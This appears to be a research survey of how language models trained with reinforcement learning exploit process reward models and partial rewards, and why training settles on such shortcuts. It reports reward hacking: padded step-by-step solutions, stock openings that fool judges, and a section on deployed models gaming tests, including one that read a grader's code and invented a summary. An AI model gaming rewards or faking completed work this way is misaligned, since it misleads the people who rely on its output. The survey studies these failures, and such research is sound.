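A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a solution as the model writes it, so that training gets a signal before the final answer. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, described early on how this can go wrong. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with the following reward, leaving aside a KL penalty:

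total reward = α × (sum of the step scores) + 1 if the final answer is correct

The constant α sets how much the steps count. The number of steps rose sharply during training, and accuracy ended up lower than with the correctness reward alone. The researchers found long strings of tiny steps in the responses. For a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Solve", which scored 0.93, and later single words and an emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The response scored a total of 146.42. Since the network gives a step at most 1 point, the response must have had at least 147 steps, and probably far more, because the later ones scored so little.

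This reward included the correct answer throughout, but the model still learned the shortcut. In the mixed scheduling reward, a list that was only sorted could earn at most a third of the total. Here the step scores had no upper limit, so padding could earn more than any correct solution. Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections that bound the total. One subtracts a fixed threshold from every step score and caps the result at zero, so a good step adds nothing and a bad step lowers the total.

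Besides padding, models can exploit a summed reward by planning without solving anything. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, analysed a response with three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. When they credited each step with the sum of the scores from that point on, the planning steps received advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and all the solution steps received negative ones. The update would therefore make planning more likely and solving less likely. Models did learn this shortcut in training, and the runs collapsed almost from the start.

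Their alternative values a response by its worst step, so adding good steps doesn't raise its value. Training on step scores this way reached about the same performance as training on checked answers, in about 30% of the training steps. But a response that makes no claims can still exploit this reward, because it contains no bad step. Cheng and colleagues list responses with one step or none among the shortcuts they observed.

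In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using only process reward models for the reward. One of these, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, checks for errors, and the reward was the lowest score it gave to any step of a solution. Within 100 training steps, the average reward reached the maximum of 1.0 and accuracy dropped to 0%. The model answered every problem with the same sentence, which said that it would solve the problem step by step. Zhao's model learned almost the same response from a different kind of judge, on different questions.

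The second reward model, from the Skywork family, estimates the chance of success, and the reward was its score for the last step. Training on this reward produced long, elaborate and mostly wrong solutions. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 3% to 4%. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had the solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, but fell to 0.472 when the solutions were reworded. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on phrasing. The other 57% may not reflect better mathematics either, because so few of the answers were right.

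Such a small model could solve almost none of these problems at the start, so its collapse is weak evidence about whether a shortcut can displace an ability a model already has, as happened in the sorting run.

The type of shortcut depends on how developers train the scoring network. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a network trained on labelled steps with one trained without them. Models exploited both networks, but exploited the second much later. Models trained with the first network could end up giving empty or nonsensical responses that still scored highly. This trivial shortcut disappeared when the researchers kept the ordinary training procedure but used labels that followed the second network's pattern. They conclude that the labels matter more than the training method.

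*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) also found that reward rose while accuracy fell with existing process reward models. Their own reward model scores each step as the log probability that it is correct, given that all earlier steps were. This score is never above zero, so adding a step cannot raise the total.

Clay and colleagues designed their five-step reward for the 117 problem to prevent these failures. The steps earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, because the researchers worried that with equal credit a model might complete three steps and stop. Three steps would have earned 0.45 at 0.15 each, but earned only 0.20 on the rising scale. As a precaution, they also deducted 0.3 from responses that went in circles without reaching the answer. They do not report a run in which a model gained extra credit by repeating steps, and their judge only recorded whether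 each step was present, so a repeated step could not have earned credit twice.

The same reward, however, allowed another shortcut. The answer 118, which comes from counting the pair (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6 whatever the reasoning. This leaves some doubt about what the model learned in the run where the average reward rose to about 0.6 without any correct answers. It may have relearned the intermediate steps, as Clay and colleagues believe, but a model that had only learned to answer 118 would earn the same reward. Counting the final answers in that run would show which happened.

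### How often finished models game their instructions

All these cases come from particular training runs or one family of puzzles. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues instead tested finished models in eight settings. Two of these settings use the same programming task, one with easy problems and the other with hard ones.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | withholding the feedback link from an angry customer more often than from a friendly one |
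| Data entry | making up an answer for a task whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | steering the user away from an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Programming, easy and hard | passing all the unit tests, including a faulty one |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | picking a wrong answer that the prompt describes as high-scoring |
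| Multiple choice, rewarded action | picking a harmful action because it carries a high reward |

Every leading model tested, most of them from 2025, gamed at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Gaming was most common in the easy programming problems, the sales task and the multiple-choice task with revealed scores.

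In one data-entry test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it had to summarise was missing. It opened the grading program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary. When the prompt told models to skip tasks they could not do, the rate of gaming in this setting fell substantially, to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for all the others. The equivalent option worked less well in the programming settings.

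The evidence that reinforcement learning raises these rates comes from the four before-and-after pairs of open models. The rate went up in seven of the eight settings. The smallest increase, 32%, was in the OLMo pair, whose earlier model had already learned from reasoning written by two models that had been through reinforcement learning. Without that pair, the smallest increase is 56%. The researchers could not tell whether the models had practised similar tricks in training or whether long reasoning makes loopholes easier to find.

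Some results favour the second explanation. All the models gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped in three of six cases. The number of shortcuts GPT-5 mini took on the train puzzles also rose with effort, from none to 32 to 83. But the two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of it, so more reasoning does not always mean more gaming.

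These tests measure something slightly different than the training runs do. In both multiple-choice settings, the prompt specifies which choice will score well. A model that picks that choice is responding to a stated incentive and may not have learned a fixed shortcut.

### Shortcuts that never stopped paying

After Alam and Rastogi changed the reward, the sorted list earned almost nothing, but the model with the longest warm-up still did not improve. In the other training runs, the reward that produced the label lists, stock openings or padded solutions stayed in place to the end, so the shortcut was still the easiest way to earn it. These reports therefore show that models learned the shortcuts, but not that training was unable to undo them. The second OLMo run shows that a better check prevents label lists when it applies from the first step, but not that it can remove them later. The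 only comparable case is the graph-search model that explored just two branches, which stayed stuck even though its reward was correct.

The shortcuts also differ in how much reward they earn. Padded solutions could earn more than any correct solution. So could the sorted list during the warm-up, since a correct schedule usually leaves out some of the activities that the sorting reward required. A label list earns exactly as much as a real rule, but the model can still learn to prefer it because it earns that reward more reliably. Suppose a group of eight responses contains four lists, two correct rules and two wrong ones. Under the GRPO formula, the lists and the correct rules each get an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong rules get −1.73. Attempts to find a rule therefore have an average advantage of −0.58, even though half of them succeed.

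How hard a shortcut is to undo probably depends on what else the model still does. The OLMo model was still finding real rules when its training ended, so after a switch to the renamed puzzles it would still have produced plenty of rewarded responses to learn from. Zhao's model would be much harder to recover because more than 99% of its responses were stock openings. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences, marked as wrong, to a judge's training data, and the resulting judge almost never accepts such openings. They do not report using it to retrain the collapsed model, which would have directly tested whether a corrected reward is enough.

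## Why does training settle on a shortcut and then fail to leave it?

Training settles on a shortcut because each update favours strategies that are already common as well as strategies that earn more. It can then fail to leave because a policy that nearly always responds the same way produces almost no evidence about alternatives. Small mathematical models show both effects exactly, but the simplest one predicts that the scheduling model would recover even after 30 updates on the sorting reward. The scheduling model did not recover, so something more is needed to explain the result.

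### The rule for how a strategy spreads

Suppose a policy chooses among a few complete strategies, such as attempting a schedule or handing in the sorted list. Each strategy a has a score θ(a), called its logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / (the sum of e^θ(b) over all strategies b)

A strategy whose logit is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. Language models use the same function to pick each token, so treating a whole strategy as one choice is a simplification.

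If strategy b earns reward r(b), the expected reward J is the sum of π(b) × r(b). Raising θ(a) slightly raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Adding up the effects on J gives

π(a)(1 − π(a))r(a) − (the sum of π(a)π(b)r(b) over the other strategies) = π(a)(r(a) − J)

The difference r(a) − J is the strategy's advantage A(a). Policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, move each logit in proportion to its effect on J, so

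growth of θ(a) = π(a) × A(a)

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) uses this form of the rule. It includes the advantage so that better strategies get a larger push. It includes the probability because the model learns only from the responses it samples, and a strategy that makes up 1% of them can contribute only 1% of the evidence.

### Why the commoner strategy wins

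Suppose one strategy makes up 30% of responses and another 10%, both earn a reward of 1, and the remaining 60% earn nothing. The expected reward is 0.4, so both strategies have an advantage of 0.6. But the first strategy's logit grows at a rate of 0.18 (0.3 × 0.6), and the second's at 0.06 (0.1 × 0.6). The first strategy therefore becomes more than three times as common as the second, which widens the gap between their growth rates further.

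*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proved that if two strategies both earn the highest reward and one starts out more likely, its probability relative to the other's keeps rising for as long as the policy gives any probability to a worse strategy. The research group Geodesic published a simpler proof in 2026, along with a toy model of three strategies. The proof follows from the rule above. When strategies a and b earn equal rewards, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities grows at A × (π(a) − π(b)), which is positive whenever a is more common than b.

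These results assume exact gradients, meaning that each update reflects the true probabilities, but real training estimates gradients from a limited number of rollouts. When Geodesic simulated this with RLOO, starting from two equally good and equally likely strategies, different runs settled on different strategies. A strategy that the policy happened to sample more often in the first few updates became more likely, so the policy sampled it even more. Outcomes varied more with small groups and a high learning rate. This variation is another reason not to rely on the single scheduling run with 20 warm-up updates.

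Geodesic modelled a case where the shortcut earns more than the real task. The policy can attempt the task honestly, hack it or fail. It can solve only 80% of the problems, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, while the hack always works and earns 1. When the two strategies started out equally likely, the policy settled on the hack. When the hack started out rare enough, the policy learned the honest strategy first, but switched to the hack with enough further training.

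The rule explains the switch. Honest attempts gain on the hack only if their probability times their advantage is larger, so the lead they need depends on the average reward so far:

| Average reward | Honest advantage | Hack advantage | How many times as common honest attempts must be to keep gaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 |
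| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 21 |

As the policy improves, honest attempts earn only average reward and stop becoming more likely, while the hack still earns more than average. In this model, starting from a good policy can therefore delay a shortcut that earns more reward than the task, but cannot prevent it.

A shortcut can also spread for a while even if it earns less reward than doing the task. Under the mixed scheduling reward, a list that was only sorted earned one third of the full reward. While the average reward is still close to zero, such lists become more common relative to correct schedules if they are already more than three times as common. This fits the earlier observation that the mixed reward worked because the model already found correct schedules often enough.

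Shortcuts also tend to be simple, and there is some theory on why simple behaviour comes first. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that deep reinforcement learning moves from simple policies with high regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy) to complex policies with low regret. Training in a gridworld, a small maze-like environment, showed these stages. The theory covers the order in which policies appear under one reward, so it could explain why a model sorts before it schedules, but not why it would keep sorting after the reward changes.

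### Evidence from language models

Geodesic warns that toy models like these do not prove that language models behave the same way. In the most controlled test, Barzdukas and colleagues built two strategies into a small model, Gemma 3 1B, and checked which one survived.

They took multiple-choice science questions and put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each. They then trained the model on example responses by two characters. Alice answers questions marked A correctly and refuses those marked B, and Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with the character's name, which shows which strategy the model has chosen. After this training, the model chose each character about half the time.

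The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions marked A only, rewarding correct answers but not the name. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions marked A and fell from 0.40 to zero on those marked B. Both sets contained the same questions, so the model still had the knowledge to answer those marked B but had stopped using the strategy that would have applied it. Training on B had the opposite effect, and the pattern also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

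This shows that reinforcement learning can select between existing strategies while leaving the strategies themselves mostly unchanged. However, the researchers designed the two strategies to be sharply separate, and a model that has learned to schedule and to sort from ordinary text may not separate them as sharply.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, studied a more natural mixture. They trained language models from scratch on mathematical text that included worked solutions in three recognisable formats, two in code and one in ordinary language, then rewarded correct answers to grade-school problems. The models soon gave nearly all their answers in one format, usually the one that had been most accurate before reinforcement learning.

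Two of their runs test the rule. In one, a model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its answers in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in the format of another dataset, TinyGSM. It then switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. In the other run, the model had been trained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data. It began with similar shares, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but it settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and its overall accuracy fell.

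The first run agrees with the rule. If the remaining 10% of answers received no reward, TinyGSM would gain on the more common format once its accuracy was about 9% higher in relative terms. The second run is hard to explain by the same calculation unless the two accuracies were very close. The rule treats the reward of each strategy as fixed, but a model also gets better at a strategy as it uses it more. The extra data may have made OpenMathInstruct1 answers easier to improve, which would let them overtake a format that was better at the start.

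A stronger KL penalty preserved some answers in a second format. Single-answer accuracy stayed about the same, and pass@64 no longer declined during training. The scheduling runs had no KL penalty, so nothing in them countered the loss of alternatives.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, addresses the same question for traits of any kind, including misaligned ones. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. They argue that such measurements give researchers a shared basis for testing the mostly qualitative explanations offered so far for why a trait spreads.

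### Slow escapes

In these toy models, exact gradients eventually lead to the best strategy. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues proved this in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) for softmax policies with a separate logit for every choice, but their proof puts no limit on how long it takes. They point out that gradients become extremely small when a policy is nearly certain of a wrong choice.

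*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) does give a limit for the case of one best action. After t updates at a learning rate of 0.4, the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most

5 / (t × c²)

where c is the lowest probability that the policy has given to the best action so far. If c is 0.01, the formula guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after 500,000 updates. If c is 0.001, it takes 50 million. These are worst-case guarantees and most runs would be faster, but they show how much depends on never letting the best action become rare.

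Mei and Osband give an example in which plain policy gradient is slow. Three strategies earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so its expected reward is 0.149. The two better strategies have similar advantages over this average, 0.851 and 0.751, but the second-best is five times as common as the best. Its logit therefore grows faster at first, at 0.0376 compared with 0.0085. The policy moves to the second-best strategy and needs more than 7,000 iterations to leave it.

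They call the reason self-trapping. Imagine that the policy has reached 98% on the second-best strategy, with 1% on each of the others:

| Strategy | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Growth of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.01 | +0.107 | +0.00107 |
| Second-best | 0.9 | 0.98 | +0.007 | +0.00686 |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.793 | −0.00793 |

The best strategy has an advantage 15 times as large as that of the second-best, yet its logit grows less than a sixth as fast. Occasional responses that use the worst strategy pull the average reward below 0.9, so the second-best strategy is above average and receives credit nearly every time the policy samples it. Without the worst strategy, the second-best would be slightly below average and would start to lose probability. In this example, the best strategy gains on the second-best near the trap only if it is at least four times as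 common as the worst. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses the same situation and notes that it can arise early in training, when most of the probability is on suboptimal actions.

Self-trapping can happen only if some responses earn less reward than the shortcut. Under a partial reward, many do, including garbled responses and failed attempts. On the train puzzles, for example, label lists passed the usual check, while many attempts at a real rule failed it.

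After the switch from the sorting reward to the answer reward, however, a sorted list with the wrong count earned zero, the lowest possible reward, so its advantage was never positive. But on the few problems without overlaps, the sorted list is the correct schedule. Any other response to those problems would probably have scored lower, so they may have reinforced the shortcut a little. On all the other problems, self-trapping cannot explain why the model failed to recover.

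### When every response earns the same

A policy can also stop changing because its responses all earn about the same. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any single prompt

size of the gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

L is the length of the output, and γ measures how strongly changes in the model's weights affect its logits. The formula does not include the average reward, so the limit is equally tight whether every response fails or every response succeeds.

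For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success probability p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). It falls from 0.5 when p is one half to 0.001 when p is one in a million, and this lowers the ceiling on the gradient by a factor of about 63. The actual gradient can be much smaller than the ceiling. In a softmax policy with only two strategies, the gradient for each logit has magnitude p(1 − p), which falls by a factor of 250,000 over the same range.

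Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in two older language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. Three contained many prompts for which the model's rewards before fine-tuning were low and nearly identical. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on these prompts less than on others. On two of the datasets, the correlations between the initial spread of a prompt's rewards and how much those rewards changed were 0.48 and 0.46. For supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.16.

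Those correlations could also arise because good responses are hard to find by sampling on prompts with little spread. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment without sampling, using classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They first trained networks to spread their probability over a few labels for each example, then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was one that the first phase had left out. On those examples, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, although supervised fine-tuning quickly did.

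This resembles the sorting switch, since a first phase made the newly rewarded answer rare. But two of the three networks classified images, and the third was a very small language model, BERT-mini, that only picked a label. The researchers also proved that, for a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/(standard deviation)². When successes are rare, this bound is about 1/p.

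They doubted that near-certainty itself would often be a problem, because language models rarely put almost all their probability on one output. That is true of a model fresh from pretraining, but training on a partial reward can make a model nearly certain. The model that learned to fool its judge responded to more than 99% of questions with a stock opening. Rewards can also have no spread when the responses vary, as when a thousand differently worded responses all earn zero.

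Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, call the result sub-optimal policy saturation. They say it can arise from a change in the environment after the policy has converged, earlier training on a different task, or an unlucky series of noisy updates. The sorting warm-up combines the first two.

They also show that random noise in the rewards does not help. Suppose a policy always picks the first of three actions, and the rewards are 0, 0 and 1 plus some noise. The usual update multiplies the reward's deviation from the average by the difference between the action taken, written as (1, 0, 0), and the policy's probabilities, which are also (1, 0, 0). That difference is zero, so lucky and unlucky rewards leave the policy unchanged. When the policy is almost certain, both the average update and its random variation are nearly zero,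 so the policy does not drift away by chance.

### A two-strategy model of the sorting switch

A simplified calculation for the scheduling model combines these results. Suppose the policy has only two strategies, a correct attempt with probability p and the sorted list with probability 1 − p. Under the sorting reward, the list earns 1 and the correct attempt earns 0. After the switch, the rewards are reversed.

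After the switch, the expected reward is p. The correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − p, so its logit grows at p(1 − p), and the logit of the sorted list falls at the same rate. The difference between them grows at 2p(1 − p). Since p changes at p(1 − p) times the growth of this difference,

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²

Before the switch, every advantage has the opposite sign, so dp/dt = −2p²(1 − p)². Time t counts updates multiplied by the learning rate. Starting from an even split, the policy takes the following times to reach a given p, and the same times to get back:

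| Probability of a correct attempt | Time to fall there from 50% | Time to return to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 54 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 506 |

Rare strategies recover slowly because the policy seldom tries them. Their decline slows for the same reason, since a policy that hardly ever attempts a schedule is hardly ever penalized for it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation preserves this symmetry, because swapping the two rewards flips the sign of every advantage without changing its size.

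With exact gradients, undoing 30 updates on the sorting reward should take another 30 updates, and a run of the standard length still had 90 updates left. So vanishing gradients alone don't explain why the model failed to improve.

The calculation also suggests that correct attempts should still have been fairly common. If ten warm-up updates lowered p from 50% to 10%, then 30 updates would lower it to about 3%. GRPO's division would lower it further, but not below about 1.5%. Even at 1.5%, a batch of 2,048 rollouts would contain about 30 correct ones.

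### Correct answers that training never samples

Exact gradients account for every possible response, however unlikely, while sampled training uses only the responses the model produced. If none of the 2,048 rollouts is correct, all the rewards are zero, and so is the gradient from the reward. The exact gradient would be very small but would still point in the right direction. With no KL penalty, nothing else moves the policy back.

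In 90 updates, the model produces 2,048 × 90 = 184,320 rollouts. If p stays the same for the whole period, the chance that none of them is correct is (1 − p)^184,320:

| Probability of a correct answer | Expected correct answers in 90 updates | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 184 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | about 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.18 | 83% |
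| 1 in 10 million | 0.018 | 98% |

Finite sampling can therefore prevent a recovery that would otherwise be slow, but only if correct answers have become extremely rare. p must be below about 4 in a million for there to be a better than even chance of never sampling one. The two-strategy model gives no reason to expect p to be that low after 30 updates, but it leaves out two features of real training that could make correct answers much rarer.

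One reason is that a language model builds its answer from many separate choices. Suppose a correct schedule leaves out six activities, and the model leaves out each one independently with probability s. It then gets all six right with probability s⁶. If the sorting reward lowers s from 70% to 10%, the success rate falls from about 12% to one in a million, even though the model still makes each individual choice correctly 10% of the time.

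This also makes recovery slower than the damage, even with exact gradients. The sorting reward gave partial credit for a partly correct list. If each of the six omissions reduced the reward by a sixth, the reward penalized every omission, whatever the model did with the other activities. After the switch, an omission earns reward only if the model gets the other five right in the same response. If all six choices also share one logit, s falls from 70% to 10% in about 17 units of time and takes about 36,000 to return to 70%.

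The other feature is the optimizer, which turns gradients into changes in the weights. The standard optimizer, Adam, rescales the gradient of each batch, so the updates need not shrink when the gradient does. As long as some groups still contain a worse response, the logits can keep moving at nearly full speed. When a logit falls at a constant speed, the probability of its choice falls exponentially. After the switch, Adam would also enlarge a weak signal from a few correct answers, but it cannot enlarge a signal of zero.

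### Would the easy problems have rescued the model?

Not all the scheduling problems were hard, which counts against any explanation based on rare successes. In the sample problem, the correct schedule leaves out only two of five activities. If s were 10%, the model would solve it about once in a hundred attempts. If the problems were spread evenly over lengths of 5 to 16 activities, each batch would contain about 171 rollouts on five-activity problems, and one or two of those would be correct. The model could learn from these to leave activities out, and then do so on longer problems too.

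So s must have been far below 10% by the end of the longest warm-up, which is possible if its logit falls at a constant rate. Suppose again that the first ten updates lower s from 70% to 10%. The table shows the results if the logit keeps falling at that rate and s does not change after the switch. It covers only five-activity problems with two omissions.

| Warm-up updates | Chance of leaving out one activity | Chance of leaving out both | Expected successes in the rest of a 120-update run |
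|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 188 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 1 in 36,000 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.025% | 1 in 16 million | 0.001 |

This matches what Alam and Rastogi saw, with recovery after 10 updates, great difficulty after 20 and none after 30. But the starting numbers are invented, and different ones would give a different pattern, so the table shows only that finite sampling could produce this pattern within 30 updates. After 30 updates, problems that require a single omission would still produce an occasional success, but the full list would also still earn reward on problems with no overlaps.

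How much success on one problem helps with others depends on the parameters they share. The toy models give each strategy its own logit, whereas a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. Sharing can help recovery, as it did with the easy scheduling problems, or prevent it. The graph-search model that explored only two branches was rewarded for this on half of its problems, and those updates also shaped its behaviour on the other half. Mei and Osband prove that an altered update rule escapes wrong strategies quickly when logits are separate, but they also construct a case with shared parameters in which it can get stuck. In their experiment with a small network that classified handwritten digits, the altered rule still recovered faster than the ordinary one.

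### Rare or lost?

All these explanations assume that the model could still have learned to schedule if it had seen some correct schedules. Training on the sorting reward may instead have damaged the model's ability to learn, so that even frequent rewards would have had little effect. Thirty updates is a short time for that much damage, but the accuracy curves are not enough to rule it out.

Experiments with language models have tested how training settles on a strategy more directly than why it stays there. In both the Alice and Bob models and the *Echo Chamber* runs, one existing strategy displaced others. The closest tests of why training stays are those by Razin and colleagues on GPT-2 and T5-base, but the identical rewards in those tests resulted from pretraining, not from training on an earlier reward. The evidence for self-trapping and saturation comes from proofs and from experiments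 with much smaller systems.

Two measurements on the scheduling model would separate the remaining explanations. Sampling enough responses at the switch would show how rare correct answers had become on easy and on hard problems. Training a copy of the model on a few worked schedules would show whether it could still learn from them. If the copy learned as quickly as the original model does, its ability to learn was intact, and the lack of rewarded responses was the likelier cause. Razin and colleagues made essentially this comparison in their label experiments, where supervised fine-tuning soon taught the networks the answers that reinforcement learning had failed to teach them.

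## When does a partial reward followed by the full reward work?

Switching from a partial reward to the full reward works best when the model cannot solve the task at first but finds a few complete solutions while it learns to earn partial credit. On one set of programming puzzles, the switch took a model from solving none of them to solving nearly all. On ordinary programming problems, where the full reward already worked alone, the switch made almost no difference. After the longest sorting warm-up, the scheduling model did not recover. One possible explanation is that a program that passes all its tests has solved the problem, whereas the scheduling model can sort perfectly whether or not its schedule is correct.

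### From no solutions to nearly all

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wanted puzzles that no model had seen before, so for *RL Grokking Recipe* they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. They replaced the game's drawings with a small programming language of their own. Each robot carries a tape with a sequence of colours on it. A "puller" removes the first colour and sends the robot along a route that depends on that colour, while a "painter" adds a colour to the end. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject all others.

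A checker tries each factory on a set of test robots. The full reward is 1 if the factory handles every test correctly and 0 otherwise, and the partial reward is the share of tests passed. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the HAS puzzles in 128 tries each. Sun and colleagues trained it on 742 of them without a KL penalty, using 768 responses per update (16 for each of 48 puzzles).

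| Reward during training | Result |
|---|---|
| Full reward throughout | no progress |
| Share of tests passed throughout | levelled off after about 100 updates, with complete solutions below 0.01% |
| Share of tests passed, then full reward | about 450 flat updates, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The first run stalled because it received no reward. The second stalled despite receiving plenty of reward, and the GRPO formula suggests why. Suppose that one of 16 responses passes every test, eight pass 80% of the tests and seven pass 40%.

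| Responses | Advantage, share of tests passed | Advantage, full reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 complete solution | +1.69 | +3.87 |
| 8 that pass 80% | +0.76 each | −0.26 each |
| 7 that pass 40% | −1.11 each | −0.26 each |

Under the partial reward, the eight incomplete programs together receive more than three times as much positive advantage as the complete one, while under the full reward only the complete program receives any. If the incomplete programs share an approach that can never pass the remaining tests, training on the partial reward strengthens that approach. For example, a factory that accepts every robot passes every test in which acceptance is correct.

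Clay and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave partial credit for close copies in their exact-sentence task. The model that didn't already know the sentence reached nearly 50% with partial credit, compared with only 10% under the full reward. But a version that already knew the sentence did better with the full reward, probably because a close copy earns almost as much partial credit as the exact sentence.

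### The 450 flat updates

The model produced about 345,600 responses during the flat stretch. If one in 10,000 was complete, training had about 35 successes to learn from, and if one in 100,000 was, it had three or four. Either number is very small, but enough for a slow start.

The sudden rise could also happen without a sudden discovery. In the two-strategy model from the previous section, a policy that climbs from 0.1% to 50% correct spends about nine-tenths of that time below 1%. Sun and colleagues call the rise "grokking" and believe that the policy discovers the key strategy at that moment. The word originally described networks that memorise their training examples and only much later begin to solve new ones, whereas here the score jumped on the training puzzles. Inspecting the rare early successes would show which explanation is right, since the two-strategy model predicts that they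 already used the final method.

Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another family, showed the same flat stretch and sudden rise on HAS. So did Qwen3-4B when it learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, although it received only the full reward and could already solve a few of the basic problems. The evidence that the warm-up helped is therefore the contrast with the run that used the full reward from the start, not the shape of the curve. The published settings list one random seed, and with so few successes, luck could change the length of the flat stretch considerably.

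Sun and colleagues found two ways to make the rise come earlier, but both had drawbacks. The first was replay, in which they added as many as three recent successful responses to a puzzle's group when that puzzle came up again. After the rise, performance climbed more slowly than with ordinary GRPO, probably because the old responses no longer matched what the current model would write. Replay also cannot supply a first success, so it depends on the warm-up or on luck. The second was feedback, in which they inserted the tests that a finished program had failed and let the model continue writing. This made training less stable, and the model often kept its wrong program even after seeing the failed tests.

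### Where the warm-up helped less, or failed

A warm-up can also help a model that succeeds occasionally. On the REGEX family, where the tape must match a more general pattern, Qwen3-4B started with a low but non-zero success rate. After 100 warm-up updates, it improved faster and more steadily under the full reward than a model with no warm-up, whose performance sometimes dropped. But the gains may not last. In one REGEX run, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the puzzles.

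On the harder PREPEND family, the warm-up failed. The share of tests passed rose modestly and levelled off, and the share of complete solutions stayed at zero. A switch could not have helped at that point, because the full reward would have had nothing to reward. (Training on related puzzles first is another option, though only one of the two families that Sun and colleagues tried as preparation for HAS worked.)

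HAS and PREPEND would have looked similar when the reward switched. If one in 10,000 responses is a complete solution, a researcher must check about 30,000 responses, or 39 updates' worth, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A small sample with no complete solutions therefore doesn't mean the switch will fail.

### Later tests of the switch

The most direct follow-up, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit from giving a partial reward first. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on ordinary programming problems for 768 updates. For the first 256 updates of one run, they rewarded the share of tests passed, then switched to the full reward.

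| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward throughout | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Share of tests passed throughout | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Share of tests passed, then full reward | 40.6% | 57.8% |

The partial reward sped up early training, but the advantage faded. Using it until the end left pass@16 about two points lower than using the full reward, and a similar gap appeared with a second algorithm and with two other models. The run that switched to the full reward did not have this gap.

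Unlike with HAS, the model could solve enough of these problems for the full reward to work by itself. Li and colleagues compared the two unswitched runs problem by problem to check whether the average hid a gain from the partial reward on the hardest problems. Only 97 of the 3,521 training problems came out differently, and these split almost evenly between the two rewards.

They also examined the effect of training on the partial reward before any complete solution appears. For 392 problems on which all 16 responses had failed, they applied a single small update and found that, on average, it barely raised the probability of a known correct program. A judge model then sorted the failed programs into those that needed a small repair and those that used the wrong approach. In 57% of the problems, the update favoured at least one program with the wrong approach and penalised at least one that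 was nearly right. For one problem about multiplying the entries of a grid, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while a program much closer to the solution passed fewer because of a logical error.

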